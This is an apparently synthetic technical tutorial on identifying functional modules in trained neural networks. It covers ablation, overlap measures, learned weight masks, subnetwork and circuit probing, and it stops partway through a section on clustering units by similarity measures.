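# Identifying functional modules in trained neural networks

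## What a functional module is and what has to be chosen before looking for one

A functional module is a set of units or weights in a trained neural network that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers look for modules to understand how a network reaches its outputs, and because knowing which parts do what might let them repair or remove one ability without affecting the others. The idea is older than artificial networks. Neurologists infer that two abilities rely on separate machinery when damage to one brain region impairs only the first and damage to another region impairs only the second, a pattern called a double dissociation. In an artificial network, experimenters can damage any part they choose and then restore it.

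A neural network is a long calculation made of simple pieces called units. Each unit outputs a single number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activations of the units that feed into it by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common one, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The units form an input layer, one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the main components are attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks are small layered networks that process each position separately.

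To ablate part of a network means to remove it, or replace its activation, and see what the network can no longer do. The simplest way is to set a weight to zero, or to hold a unit's activation at zero on every input. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, do this to whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Removing almost any part lowers a network's accuracy somewhat, so they also remove a random set with the same number of heads and blocks, and count only the damage beyond what the random removal causes.

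### Functional modules and weight clusters

The definition of a functional module used here comes from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020). They first choose a target function, which is a computation specified by a set of inputs and correct outputs. The module is the subset of weights responsible for that computation.

A weight cluster, by contrast, is a set of units strongly connected to one another and weakly to the rest, and it can be found from the weights alone, without running the network. A weight cluster is a candidate for a functional module but needs a separate test, because dense connections within groups and sparse connections between them do not guarantee a division of labour. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman trained networks with two densely connected halves and few connections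 between them. The task involved two handwritten digits, and the halves could have divided it by each recognizing one digit and passing on a single bit. They reliably specialized in one digit each only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

Researchers use the word "functional" in different ways. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) classify the method of Csordás and colleagues as "structural" because it works on weights, and reserve "functional" for methods that work on activations. Csordás and colleagues call their own modules functional because each one corresponds to a named computation. Two papers can therefore disagree about whether a network is functionally modular only because they define the term differently.

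### Units can be wires

Units are fewer and easier to observe than weights, but Csordás and colleagues argue that units may only pass on signals that the weights transform. Two computations can therefore run through the same units without sharing any weights. Their example is the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, which are units whose activations control what the network stores. Either the current input or the stored state can set a gate, and the two routes use different weights to reach the same gating units.

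An example is a toy network with four inputs (a, b, c, d), two hidden ReLU units (h1, h2) and two outputs (s, t). Output s should give a + b, and output t should give c − d. At any time, one pair of inputs (a and b, or c and d) is positive and the other pair is zero. Inputs a and c feed h1, and b and d feed h2, each with weight 1. Both hidden units feed s with weight 1. For t, the weight from h1 is 1 and the weight from h2 is −1. Every other weight is zero.

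With a = 3 and b = 2, the hidden activations are 3 and 2, and s is 5. With c = 3 and d = 2, the hidden activations are again 3 and 2, and t is 1. Someone watching only the hidden units could not tell the addition from the subtraction. Yet the addition uses four weights and the subtraction uses four others. Ablation gives the following:

| Part removed | 3 + 2, read at s | 3 − 2, read at t |
|---|---|---|
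| nothing | 5 | 1 |
| unit h1 | 2 | −2 |
| unit h2 | 3 | 3 |
| weight from a to h1 | 2 | 1 |
| weight from h2 to t | 5 | 3 |

An analyst who ablates units would report one mechanism, because removing either hidden unit spoils both computations, but an analyst who ablates weights would report two modules.

The two computations use separate weights, but they can still interfere with each other because they share hidden units. If both pairs arrive together, with a = c = 3 and b = d = 2, the hidden activations become 6 and 4, and the outputs are 10 and 2, both wrong. Csordás and colleagues ran into this problem with their feedforward networks (those without recurrent connections), so they fed in one pair of numbers at a time.

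### Three choices before the search

As the toy network shows, one choice in every analysis is what kind of part to use. Options include single weights, units, and model components such as attention heads. A more recent option is the parameter component. Parameter components are weight vectors that add up to the network's full weights, and each is meant to implement one mechanism.

The same model can look unspecialized or quite specialized depending on the size of the parts examined. Li and Subramani looked for the parts behind six tasks in five language models. When the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own parts lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the parts found for other tasks. The difference was 29.4 points when they used the same scoring method on individual MLP neurons.

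Even single units may be the wrong pieces, because a computation can lie along a direction in activation space that mixes many units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks and scored how cleanly ablation could separate two of the tasks, with 0 meaning no double dissociation. In networks whose units use the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends, ablating sets of units scored 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of units raised this only to 0.08. Rotating the activation space and then removing a group of the new directions scored 0.37, and using a more general linear transformation scored 0.47. A learned rotation has far more freedom than a selection of units, so the search alone should produce some gain. Saha and colleagues guard against this by testing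 the ablations on held-out data. Their result shows that a network can still have modules when none of its units is specialized.

An analyst also has to decide whether to name the target function in advance. Csordás and colleagues name it, then train a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights to remove and which to keep. Lange and colleagues instead group units that behave alike and leave open what each group computes. A search for a named function, such as addition, will never find a computation nobody thought of, and it will return some set of weights whenever the network can add, even if those weights form no separable piece. Grouping units without naming a function avoids both problems, but the groups have no labels, and working out what each one computes can be most of the work.

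The word "function" can refer to what drives a part of a network or to what that part affects. Suppose two units in a digit classifier both become active on curved strokes, but one raises the score for "8" while the other lowers the score for "1". They belong together if units are grouped by what drives them, but may not if units are grouped by what they affect. Lange and colleagues call these the upstream and downstream senses of function. In small fully connected networks, they found that different upstream measures mostly agreed on how to group the units, as did different downstream measures, but that the upstream groups were largely unrelated to the downstream ones. Ablation is a downstream test, so groups found with an upstream measure may fail it even if both the grouping and the test were done correctly.

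### Specialization, reuse and composition

Two properties matter most when comparing modules. Specialization means that different computations use different parts of the network. Reuse means that the same computation uses the same parts when it is needed in several places or tasks. Csordás and colleagues treat both as matters of degree, and a network can have either without the other.

Suppose a network has to compute a + b, c + d and e × f. It might use 100 weights for a + b, another 100 for c + d and 380 more for e × f. The network is then fully specialized but reuses nothing, since it has learned addition twice. Or all three results might depend on the same 500 weights, so that ablating any of them damages both sums and the product. Every weight is then reused, but none is specialized. An engineer would presumably build one adder for both sums and a separate multiplier, a design with high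 specialization and high reuse.

Csordás and colleagues saw something close to the wasteful design with two adders when they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, each pair with its own inputs and outputs. After they removed every weight that a feedforward network needed for one pair, it still got 94% of the answers right on the other pair, but only 20% on the pair that had depended on them.

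Reuse means using the same weight, not an equal weight somewhere else, so some weights cannot be reused when inputs are separate. To check their method, Csordás and colleagues edited a trained two-pair network by copying the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers received the same signals from both. Their masks then showed almost perfect sharing in the hidden layers and none in the first and last layers, where the weights were identical copies in different positions. The check also shows that the method can detect reuse, which one might doubt when it finds none.

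Compositionality is a third property, and people often confuse it with reuse. A compositional solution builds a complex computation from simpler ones, using the result of one as input to the next. When a transformer computes a × b × c this way, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. The solution is compositional, but the network needs two multipliers instead of reusing one. A network can also reuse a module without composition, for example by computing a + b and c + d with the same adder and sending both sums straight to the output.

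The two can also occur together. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on several rules at once with a penalty that favours few connections. They extracted the sets of weights that mattered for particular rules, connected these sets along alternative pathways and recovered a composite computation without changing any weight. The network had already learned this composite, so the experiment doesn't show whether such parts would also combine into something new.

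### Measuring overlap

Specialization and reuse both come down to comparing sets of parts, and two ratios do most of the work. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of elements two sets share, divided by the number in either. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the shared elements by the size of the smaller set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{IoMin} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

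Both are 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets, but they can differ widely when one set is much larger than the other. In one of the networks of Csordás and colleagues, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Suppose addition uses 100 weights, all of which are among the 380 that multiplication uses. The union is 380, so IoU is 100/380, or 0.26, while IoMin is 100/100, or 1. For sets of these sizes, 0.26 is the highest possible IoU, though it could be mistaken for a sign of near-separation. Csordás and colleagues attribute part of the low IoU they measured to this difference in size.

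IoMin has the opposite weakness, as it can be high simply because one set is large. If the larger set holds 80% of the network's weights, about 80% of a small set picked at random will fall inside it, giving an IoMin of about 0.8.

For the same reason an IoU means little until one knows what chance would give. Suppose each of two sets includes any given part with probability p, independently of the other set. A part is in both sets with probability p². It is in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is the ratio of the two:

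$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

Here the expectation of the ratio equals the ratio of the expectations, which is not true in general. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. Ecologists use the same index to test whether two species tend to live on the same islands. However many parts the union contains, each has the same chance, p/(2 − p), of lying in both sets, so the expected share is always the same. For sets of unequal size, the formula becomes $p_1p_2/(p_1 + p_2 - p_1p_2)$. When each set holds half of the parts, chance overlap is one third, the value that *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* also gives. When an analyst picks a fixed share of the parts, such as the top 10%, the formula is a close approximation as long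 as the sets are not tiny.

At p = 10%, the chance overlap between two unrelated sets is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. At p = 0.1%, it is 0.001/1.999, or about 0.0005. A measured IoU of 0.05 is therefore about chance level when p = 10%, but about a hundred times chance when p = 0.1%.

Measured overlap is often far above chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits, the small sets of parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behavior, across variants of the same task. Each circuit contained the 5% of connections with the highest attribution scores, which are gradient-based estimates of how much each connection contributes to an output. Average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, compared with 0.026 expected by chance.

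The components behind two tasks can easily overlap more than random sets do, so exceeding that baseline is not strong evidence of shared machinery. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between the attention heads and MLP blocks behind different tasks, some as unrelated as addition and school science questions. Their selection rule admits at most 20% of the components, so the overlap expected by chance is no higher than 0.11. They attribute the high overlap to some components being necessary for nearly everything, and say that tasks can share a component without sharing an algorithm. The overlap with an unrelated task is therefore a more demanding baseline than the overlap with a random set, and any overlap offered as evidence of reuse should exceed both.

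The top of the IoU scale also needs checking, because if a network holds redundant copies of a computation, two searches for the same function can find different copies. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks for the same target function in an image classifier and got an average IoU of 0.93, so 0.93, rather than 1, is the score to expect when two masks in that network pick out the same module.

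A small IoU between two tasks' circuits does not prove that the tasks rely on different computations. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, therefore also measure functional overlap. They run the model on one task while leaving intact only the connections in the other task's circuit. All other connections carry activations from an altered input with a different correct answer. A score near 1 means that the other task's circuit is enough to do the task, whatever the IoU, and a score near 0 means that it contributes almost nothing.

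## Finding the weights that perform a named function

Once an analyst has named a target function, a mask can single out the weights that perform it. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks by repeatedly adjusting numbers to reduce an error, can train the mask as well. Csordás and colleagues did this with feedforward, recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks, in seven steps:

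1. Train the network on its full task until it performs well.
2. Freeze the weights. Nothing in the later steps changes them.
3. Choose a target function and collect examples of it. Csordás and colleagues always used part of the original training data, for example only the additions from a network trained on both addition and multiplication. The network has then already learned what the mask is supposed to isolate.
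4. Give every weight its own adjustable number, a logit, which sets the probability of keeping that weight. A logit of l stands for a probability of σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). All logits start at about 2.2, a probability of 0.9.
5. Draw a zero or a one for each weight according to its probability, multiply the weights by these numbers, and run examples of the target function through the resulting network.
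6. Adjust the logits to reduce the network's errors plus a penalty on high logits. Repeat steps 5 and 6 many times.
7. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5 and set the others to zero.

In their arithmetic experiments, the network trained for 20,000 steps and each mask for another 20,000. They split every batch into four parts and drew a different mask for each, which gives a better gradient estimate.

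The masks have to be binary, meaning they either keep a weight or remove it, because a mask with values in between could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. The adder in the toy network above outputs a + b because both hidden units connect to s with weight 1. Multiplying both weights by 0.5 would make it output the average of a and b, which it never learned to compute.

### One weight, one training step

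Zeros and ones are awkward for gradient descent. A tiny change in a logit almost never changes the outcome of a draw, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Csordás and colleagues therefore first draw a number s between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the logit. They use a formula called the Gumbel-sigmoid:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{l - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and τ is a constant called the temperature, which they set to 1. They then round s to get the mask value b, using the straight-through estimator:

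$$b = [\mathbb{1}_{s > 0.5} - s]_{\text{stop}} + s$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The two copies of s cancel when the network runs, so b is exactly 0 or 1. But the bracket is treated as a constant when the gradient is computed, so b has the same gradient with respect to the logit as s. The estimator is an approximation, but it acts directly on the weights, so each gradient path crosses it at most once and the errors don't build up from layer to layer.

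The formula for s keeps each weight with exactly the intended probability, σ(l). Rearranging s > 0.5 gives U₁ > U₂^(eˡ). For a fixed U₂, this happens with probability 1 − U₂^(eˡ), and averaging over U₂ gives 1 − 1/(eˡ + 1), which equals σ(l).

The penalty is the sum of all the logits, multiplied by a constant α:

$$r = \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

For example, a weight of 0.5 might have a logit of 2.2, with random numbers U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.8. The logarithms of the random numbers are −1.204 and −0.223. Their ratio is 5.40, and its logarithm is 1.69. Subtracting 1.69 from 2.2 leaves 0.51, so s is σ(0.51) = 0.625. This is above 0.5, so b is 1 and the network uses the weight in this step. If U₁ had been 0.1, s would have been 0.47, and the network would have run without the weight.

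Suppose the gradient of the network's error with respect to the masked weight is −0.4, so the error would fall if the masked weight were larger. Multiplying by the weight gives a gradient of −0.2 for b. Multiplying again by the slope of s, which is s(1 − s) = 0.234, gives −0.047 for the logit. If α is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.01, for a total of −0.037. A step of size 1 against the gradient raises the logit from 2.2 to 2.237 and the probability of keeping the weight from 0.900 to about 0.904.

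If a weight doesn't affect the target function, only the penalty changes its logit. The logit falls by 0.01 per step and drops below zero after 220 steps. If it stays there, step 7 removes the weight. The gradient also reaches weights that the current draw has removed, so a weight can recover if the network turns out to depend on it.

Rounding can go wrong when the network contains many interchangeable weights. Suppose any one of 20 weights would do, and each has a 0.2 probability of being kept. At least one is kept in almost 99% of the draws, so the network works well throughout mask training, but step 7 then removes all 20. Csordás and colleagues had this problem with SCAN, a dataset of simple commands to translate into sequences of actions. Their network represented each word by a long list of numbers, which created many redundant routes into the hidden layer, and rounding deleted all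 of that layer's input weights. They fixed this by shortening the lists to 16 numbers. They found that the probabilities generally settled close to 0 or 1, where rounding is safe.

The final mask still needs its own test. Shi and colleagues point out that removing many weights at once changes the activations that reach the remaining weights, so estimates made one weight at a time may not hold for the whole set. They also note that accuracy drops only when an answer changes from right to wrong. A mask can therefore change the outputs considerably without lowering accuracy.

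### Setting the penalty

The value of α determines how many weights survive, and a bad choice can produce almost any amount of apparent sharing. Csordás and colleagues set it by training a mask on the full task, which should require all the weights the network uses. They raise α until accuracy starts to fall, then lower it slightly until accuracy is adequate again, for example above 95% of the original (about 93% for a network that originally scored 98%).

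The exact value did not matter much, and the same setting worked for arithmetic networks with either 800 or 2,000 units per layer. The learning rate and the number of mask-training steps need some tuning too, though they are less critical. Csordás and colleagues check all these settings by confirming that a mask for the full task reduces accuracy only slightly.

If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep weights that the target functions don't need. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and two functions use 100 each, with none in common. If a weak penalty also leaves the same 400 idle weights in both masks, each mask holds 500 weights and they share 400. The IoU is then 400/600, or 0.67, even though the two modules don't overlap. If the penalty is too strong, the mask loses weights that the function needs, and the remaining weights no longer perform it.

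Networks without enough capacity for their task also tend to share more weights, which an analyst could mistake for a preference for reuse. A network large enough to solve the task may still be too small for a reliable measure of sharing. Hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 units could already handle the addition and multiplication task, but the measured sharing kept changing as Csordás and colleagues made the network larger. Repeating an analysis on a bigger network is therefore worthwhile before concluding much from the amount of sharing.

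They try not to rely on the amount of sharing, because nobody knows how much to expect from a good solution. They prefer to apply a mask and see which abilities disappear.

### Inverted masks and masks with a class left out

A mask trained on addition shows that the weights it keeps are enough for addition, but not that they are used only for addition or that the network needs them to add. To test this, Csordás and colleagues invert the mask, removing the weights it kept and restoring the ones it removed. If addition then fails and multiplication still works, addition depends on weights that multiplication doesn't need. If both fail, the functions may share weights, and the test doesn't show how the shared weights contribute to each. Csordás and colleagues say that inversion is therefore suited only to functions with entirely separate weights.

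The result can also depend on how the input and output layers are masked. In the networks that add two separate pairs of numbers, Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and gave the outer layers the mask for the full task. A feedforward network then got 7% of its answers right on the pair whose hidden weights were missing. When they left the outer layers unmasked instead, accuracy was around 90% on both pairs. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem, but they could not explain why the outer layers made such a difference. If inverting a mask fails to destroy a function, the remaining weights may therefore include a backup, and the original mask may still correctly identify the weights the network normally uses.

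Image classifiers have no obvious subtasks like addition, so Csordás and colleagues looked for the weights a network needs for only one class. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "dog". They trained one control mask on all the images and ten more, each with one class left out of the training images. Weights needed only for airplanes should be missing from the mask trained without airplane images. They kept the control mask in the output layer throughout, because training could otherwise disconnect the "airplane" output, and accuracy would drop for a reason unrelated to how the network detects airplanes.

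Comparing the network's errors with and without a class's weights also shows which images it confuses when those weights are removed. Without the airplane weights, for instance, it tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, which often have a similar blue background.

"Airplane" is always the wrong answer in a dataset without airplanes, so mask training can lower the loss by removing weights that raise the airplane score, even if the network also uses them a little for other classes. Some weights may have been removed because they hurt performance on the other nine classes, rather than because the network didn't use them for those classes. The method shows that the network can classify the other nine classes without these weights, which is slightly weaker than showing that it used them only for airplanes.

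### Whether a mask can create a function

The main objection to using masks is that a mask might produce the function it is supposed to find. A binary mask can't rescale weights, but it can still change a computation by removing them. In the toy network, removing the weight from h2 to s turns the adder into a network that copies a. An analyst who trained a mask for "copy a" would get a perfect score and could report a copying module, although the network learned only to add and subtract.

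Masks can do much more than this in large networks. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, trained masks on networks with random, untrained weights. With masking alone, a network classified 95.3% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97.7% when its weights were trained. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, masking reached 65.4% and training the weights reached 75.4%. Rescaling the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones narrowed the gap. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is itself a form of training.

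Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave each random weight a trainable score and kept the highest-scoring 30% in each layer. Applied to a large network called Wide ResNet-50, this method reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a smaller network, ResNet-34, with trained weights. This works because a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible subnetworks, so a large enough random network almost certainly contains one that performs the task, and gradient descent is good at finding it. Consistent with this, wider networks gave better results even when the number of weights kept stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best, and the number of possible subnetworks is largest when half the weights remain.

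Masking random weights also works in transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) produced all the layers of a translation model by applying different masks to a single random weight matrix. With word representations from an already trained model, the masked model reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another.

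Csordás and colleagues give several reasons why their masks should be different. Their networks are trained, so the subnetworks have been tuned to the task, which probably leaves less room for subnetworks that do something radically different. Their target functions are also parts of what the network learned, so keeping the weights that already perform them is the easiest way to get a high score. They add that the masks of Zhou and colleagues did worse on harder tasks, but this argument is weak given the ImageNet and translation results.

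The reason based on training isn't conclusive either, because masks can evidently add new abilities to a trained network. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts trained vision-language models, which process images and text, to new tasks by learning masks over their frozen weights instead of training the weights further. The choice of target function is therefore the more important safeguard, since a mask is less likely to create a new function if the analyst stays within the training data.

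### Testing the replies

Csordás and colleagues also tested the objection that masking creates a new computation by applying their trained masks to only about half of a network's layers, either the early or late ones. If the objection were right, signals from the masked half should be of little use to the unmasked half, which still works as before. They tried this on a transformer, an LSTM, an image classifier and several feedforward networks, and accuracy dropped only slightly in almost all cases.

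The exception was a feedforward network with four layers of 2,000 units that added two pairs of numbers. Masking its early layers lowered its accuracy considerably, but not close to chance. A version with 800 units per layer behaved like the other networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the large network combined several parallel pathways, and that the mask removed some of them in the early layers while the late layers still relied on the missing signals.

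This test addresses the objection most directly of all their evidence. If the mask had created a new method, the untouched layers would have to be able to use that method's intermediate results. The test can't rule out that the mask strengthened a method that played only a small part in the original network, for example by removing weights that interfered with it. The large network is also a reason for caution, because the combinatorial argument predicts trouble in oversized networks like this one, which are the kind that the advice about capacity recommends.

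Repeated masks agree closely, with a mean IoU of 93.26% across ten image classifiers, using ten pairs of classes for each classifier and two masks per pair. Unrelated masks would overlap this much by chance only if each kept about 97% of the weights. But agreement shows only that the procedure is stable. Both masks start from the same frozen weights, logits and target function, so if the procedure creates a function, it may well create the same one twice.

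The positive control with copied weights has a similar limit, since it gives little evidence about whether a mask finds a function already in the network or creates one. After Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, the masks for the two additions shared almost all of their weights in the hidden layers. This shows that the method doesn't report separate modules for every network. However, the copying also makes the two mask-training problems identical for the hidden layers, so any stable procedure would pass.

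The missing test is to run the same mask training on a network whose weights have been reset to random values. If the mask does as well on the random network, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training put the function there.

### Subnetwork probing

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, ran this test on BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text, to find out what it had learned about grammar. Researchers usually study this by training a probe, a small extra network that takes a model's activations as input and predicts, say, which words are nouns. But a probe can learn the task by itself, much as a mask can. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a subnetwork of BERT that could do the task with a simple output layer on top, training the mask and the output layer together.

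Their tasks were tagging parts of speech, working out which words in a sentence depend on which, and finding names. They trained the masks on BERT itself, on BERT with random weights in all its processing layers, and on a version in which the representations of individual words were random too. The scores, all out of 100, were:

| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
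| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependencies between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For parts of speech, a mask on random layers scored within 6 points of one on the trained model, so the score of 93.4 alone is very weak evidence of what the layers had learned. Many words are always the same part of speech, and the word representations are enough to tag them. For dependencies, the gap is 33 points, which is much better evidence that the mask found something the layers had learned in training.

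Cao and colleagues argue that masks are also less able than ordinary probes to learn a task by themselves. Their results only partly support this. With everything reset, a standard probe scored 53.3 on names, compared with 30.8 for the mask. But the mask did slightly better than the probe on parts of speech in both reset models, and the two were level on dependencies when only the layers were reset.

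Cao and colleagues also reduce the number of choices the mask can make. Csordás and colleagues use one logit per weight, but Cao and colleagues mostly use one per neuron, so a neuron's weights are kept or removed together. BERT has 72 weight matrices of 768 by 768, which gives about 55,000 choices instead of 42 million. They also tried one choice per matrix, and with only 72 yes-or-no decisions the masks still did well on parts of speech and dependencies, while standard probes needed far more information. A mask can do little to construct a grammar with 72 decisions, although the output layer on top could still learn something. The resulting module is much coarser, since a whole matrix may contain many functions.

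Cao and colleagues also use a different sampling formula. They stretch the smooth sample slightly beyond 0 and 1 and cut off whatever lies outside, so many values become exactly 0 or 1 without rounding, though values in between can occur during training. Their penalty is the average probability that a mask value isn't zero. It acts most strongly on weights that are not clearly in or out of the subnetwork and hardly at all on those that are, whereas the penalty of Csordás and colleagues acts equally on all weights. Cao and colleagues leave the penalty out for the first quarter of training and then raise it gradually, so that training can find a working subnetwork before the penalty shrinks it.

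The surviving weights were also distributed differently across layers in trained and random networks. In trained BERT, the subnetwork for parts of speech lay in lower layers than the one for dependencies, and the one for names lay higher still. With random layers, the subnetworks were spread evenly. If a mask merely exploited the large number of possible subnetworks, there would be no reason for the surviving weights to concentrate in particular layers.

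*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses subnetwork probing to look for a part of a transformer that handles new combinations of familiar elements. It trains the masks on the same examples that test this ability, so a subnetwork's success could be partly due to the mask. The paper's conclusion therefore assumes that the mask itself learns little of the task.

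### Circuit probing

A network's answer often doesn't reveal how the network computed it. To compute a² − b², for example, it could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply a + b by a − b. Training a mask on correct answers wouldn't distinguish these methods. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) instead train masks to find the weights that compute an intermediate result (*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*).

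The analyst proposes an intermediate variable, such as a², and picks one attention or MLP block. The mask selects neurons within that block. A mask scores well if the block's output vectors point in similar directions for inputs with the same value of a² and in different directions for inputs with different values. A penalty again favours small masks. Lepori and colleagues use continuous sparsification rather than drawing zeros and ones at random, so the mask values start between zero and one and gradually move to zero or one during training.

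Two tests evaluate the mask. The first takes one example output vector for each value of the variable and checks whether each new output is closest to the example with the right value. The second ablates the neurons that the mask kept and checks how the model's answers change.

In a one-layer transformer trained on a² − b² modulo 113, circuit probing found a² and −b² in the attention block but neither a + b nor a − b, so the network squares the inputs before subtracting. Standard probes agreed. The two methods disagreed on a network trained on a² + b, which doesn't require b². Standard probes recovered b² perfectly, because b² can be computed from b, while circuit probing scored 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is a useful test of the objection that masks create functions, because the mask did not construct a variable the network doesn't use, even though the information was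 available.

Ablation alone would have led to the wrong conclusion here, because removing the neurons that the failed mask had selected for b² still destroyed the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues therefore check that a mask has found the variable before they interpret the damage from removing the neurons it selected.

Lepori and colleagues also trained a network on two tasks that both need one shared intermediate result, while each needs a second result that the other doesn't use. Removing the neurons for the shared result left accuracy below 4% on both tasks. Removing those for the first task's own result left 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second, and removing those for the second task's own result left 48% on the first and 4.8% on the second. The ablations therefore only partly separated the two tasks. The neurons for the tasks' own results differed in only one of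 the block's weight matrices, so the researchers had to restrict the ablation to that matrix.

Lepori and colleagues looked in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, for the neurons that track whether a subject is singular or plural, which the model needs to choose between "is" and "are". They found them in the attention block of layer 6. Removing these neurons made the model much worse at the choice, while removing random sets of the same size from the other neurons did no harm. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found no such set for verbs. That model may track number in a way that a mask on a single block can't capture, and they warn that their method can't show that a computation is absent.

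Readers can try these methods with *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), the software library used for circuit probing. It includes tools for training masks on transformers.

### Masks in larger models

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, trained masks on language models with up to a billion weights to find the weights that perform bigram prediction, which is guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from only the current one. They used continuous sparsification with one mask value per weight and left out the weights that translate between tokens and activations. In Pythia 1B, which has about a billion weights, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights closely matched a true bigram model. The two models' surprisals, which measure how unlikely each model rated the actual next token, had a correlation of 0.96. Across models of different sizes, the correlations stopped improving at roughly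 10 million weights.

The objection is stronger here than for the arithmetic networks. The full Pythia 1B uses all the preceding text, and its surprise correlates with the bigram model's at only 0.63, so training rewards the mask for changing the model's behavior rather than preserving part of what it already does. Chang and Bergen also found bigram subnetworks in models with random weights, especially when they supplied the token weights of a trained model. These subnetworks were concentrated in the same early MLP block as in the trained models.

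They reply that the correlations are lower in random models, and that the subnetworks reproduce a feature of the full model. In both the subnetworks and the full model, the first layer turns the activations sharply from representing the current token towards predicting the next one, which random subnetworks of the same size and structure don't do. Most importantly, removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model severely damages its predictions. The trained model therefore depends on these weights, but not necessarily to make bigram predictions, because the first MLP block probably matters for nearly everything after it.

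A more recent variant masks connections as well as weights. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies a method called DiscoGP to transformers that process sound. DiscoGP assigns one logit to each weight and one to each connection between model components, then trains all the logits together with Gumbel-sigmoid samples like those above. The result shows which weights a task needs and which components must exchange signals, which a weight mask doesn't show directly. Masking connections also allows more freedom to build a function rather than find one, so a comparison with a randomly reset model is even more useful.

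All these masks keep or remove whole weights and neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that this favours mechanisms that align with individual weights or neurons, although gradient descent doesn't guarantee such alignment. If two functions each use part of the same weight's value, a mask has to either assign the whole weight to both or exclude it from one of them.

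## Grouping units by what drives them or by what they affect

An analyst needs a target function to train a mask, but may not have one to propose for an unfamiliar network. The alternative is to score the similarity of each pair of units, then group the units into clusters so that they are more similar within clusters than between them. Lange and colleagues applied eight similarity measures to the same networks, so their study shows how much the clusters depend on the measure.

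### Four ways to score similarity

The eight measures are four basic ones, each in a raw and a normalized version. Each measure uses K example inputs to compute one number for every pair of units i and j in a layer.

Activation covariance is an upstream measure. It is high when two units rise and fall together from one input to the next:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|$$

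Here h_i(x_k) is the activation of unit i on input x_k, and h̄_i is its average. Because of the absolute value, two units also count as similar if one always rises when the other falls.

Input sensitivity, also upstream, is high when small changes to an input move both units. For each input value x_p, such as one pixel of an image, it multiplies the two units' derivatives with respect to that value:

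$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart. It is high when changes in the two units move the same outputs y_q:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{q}\frac{\partial y_q}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_q}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

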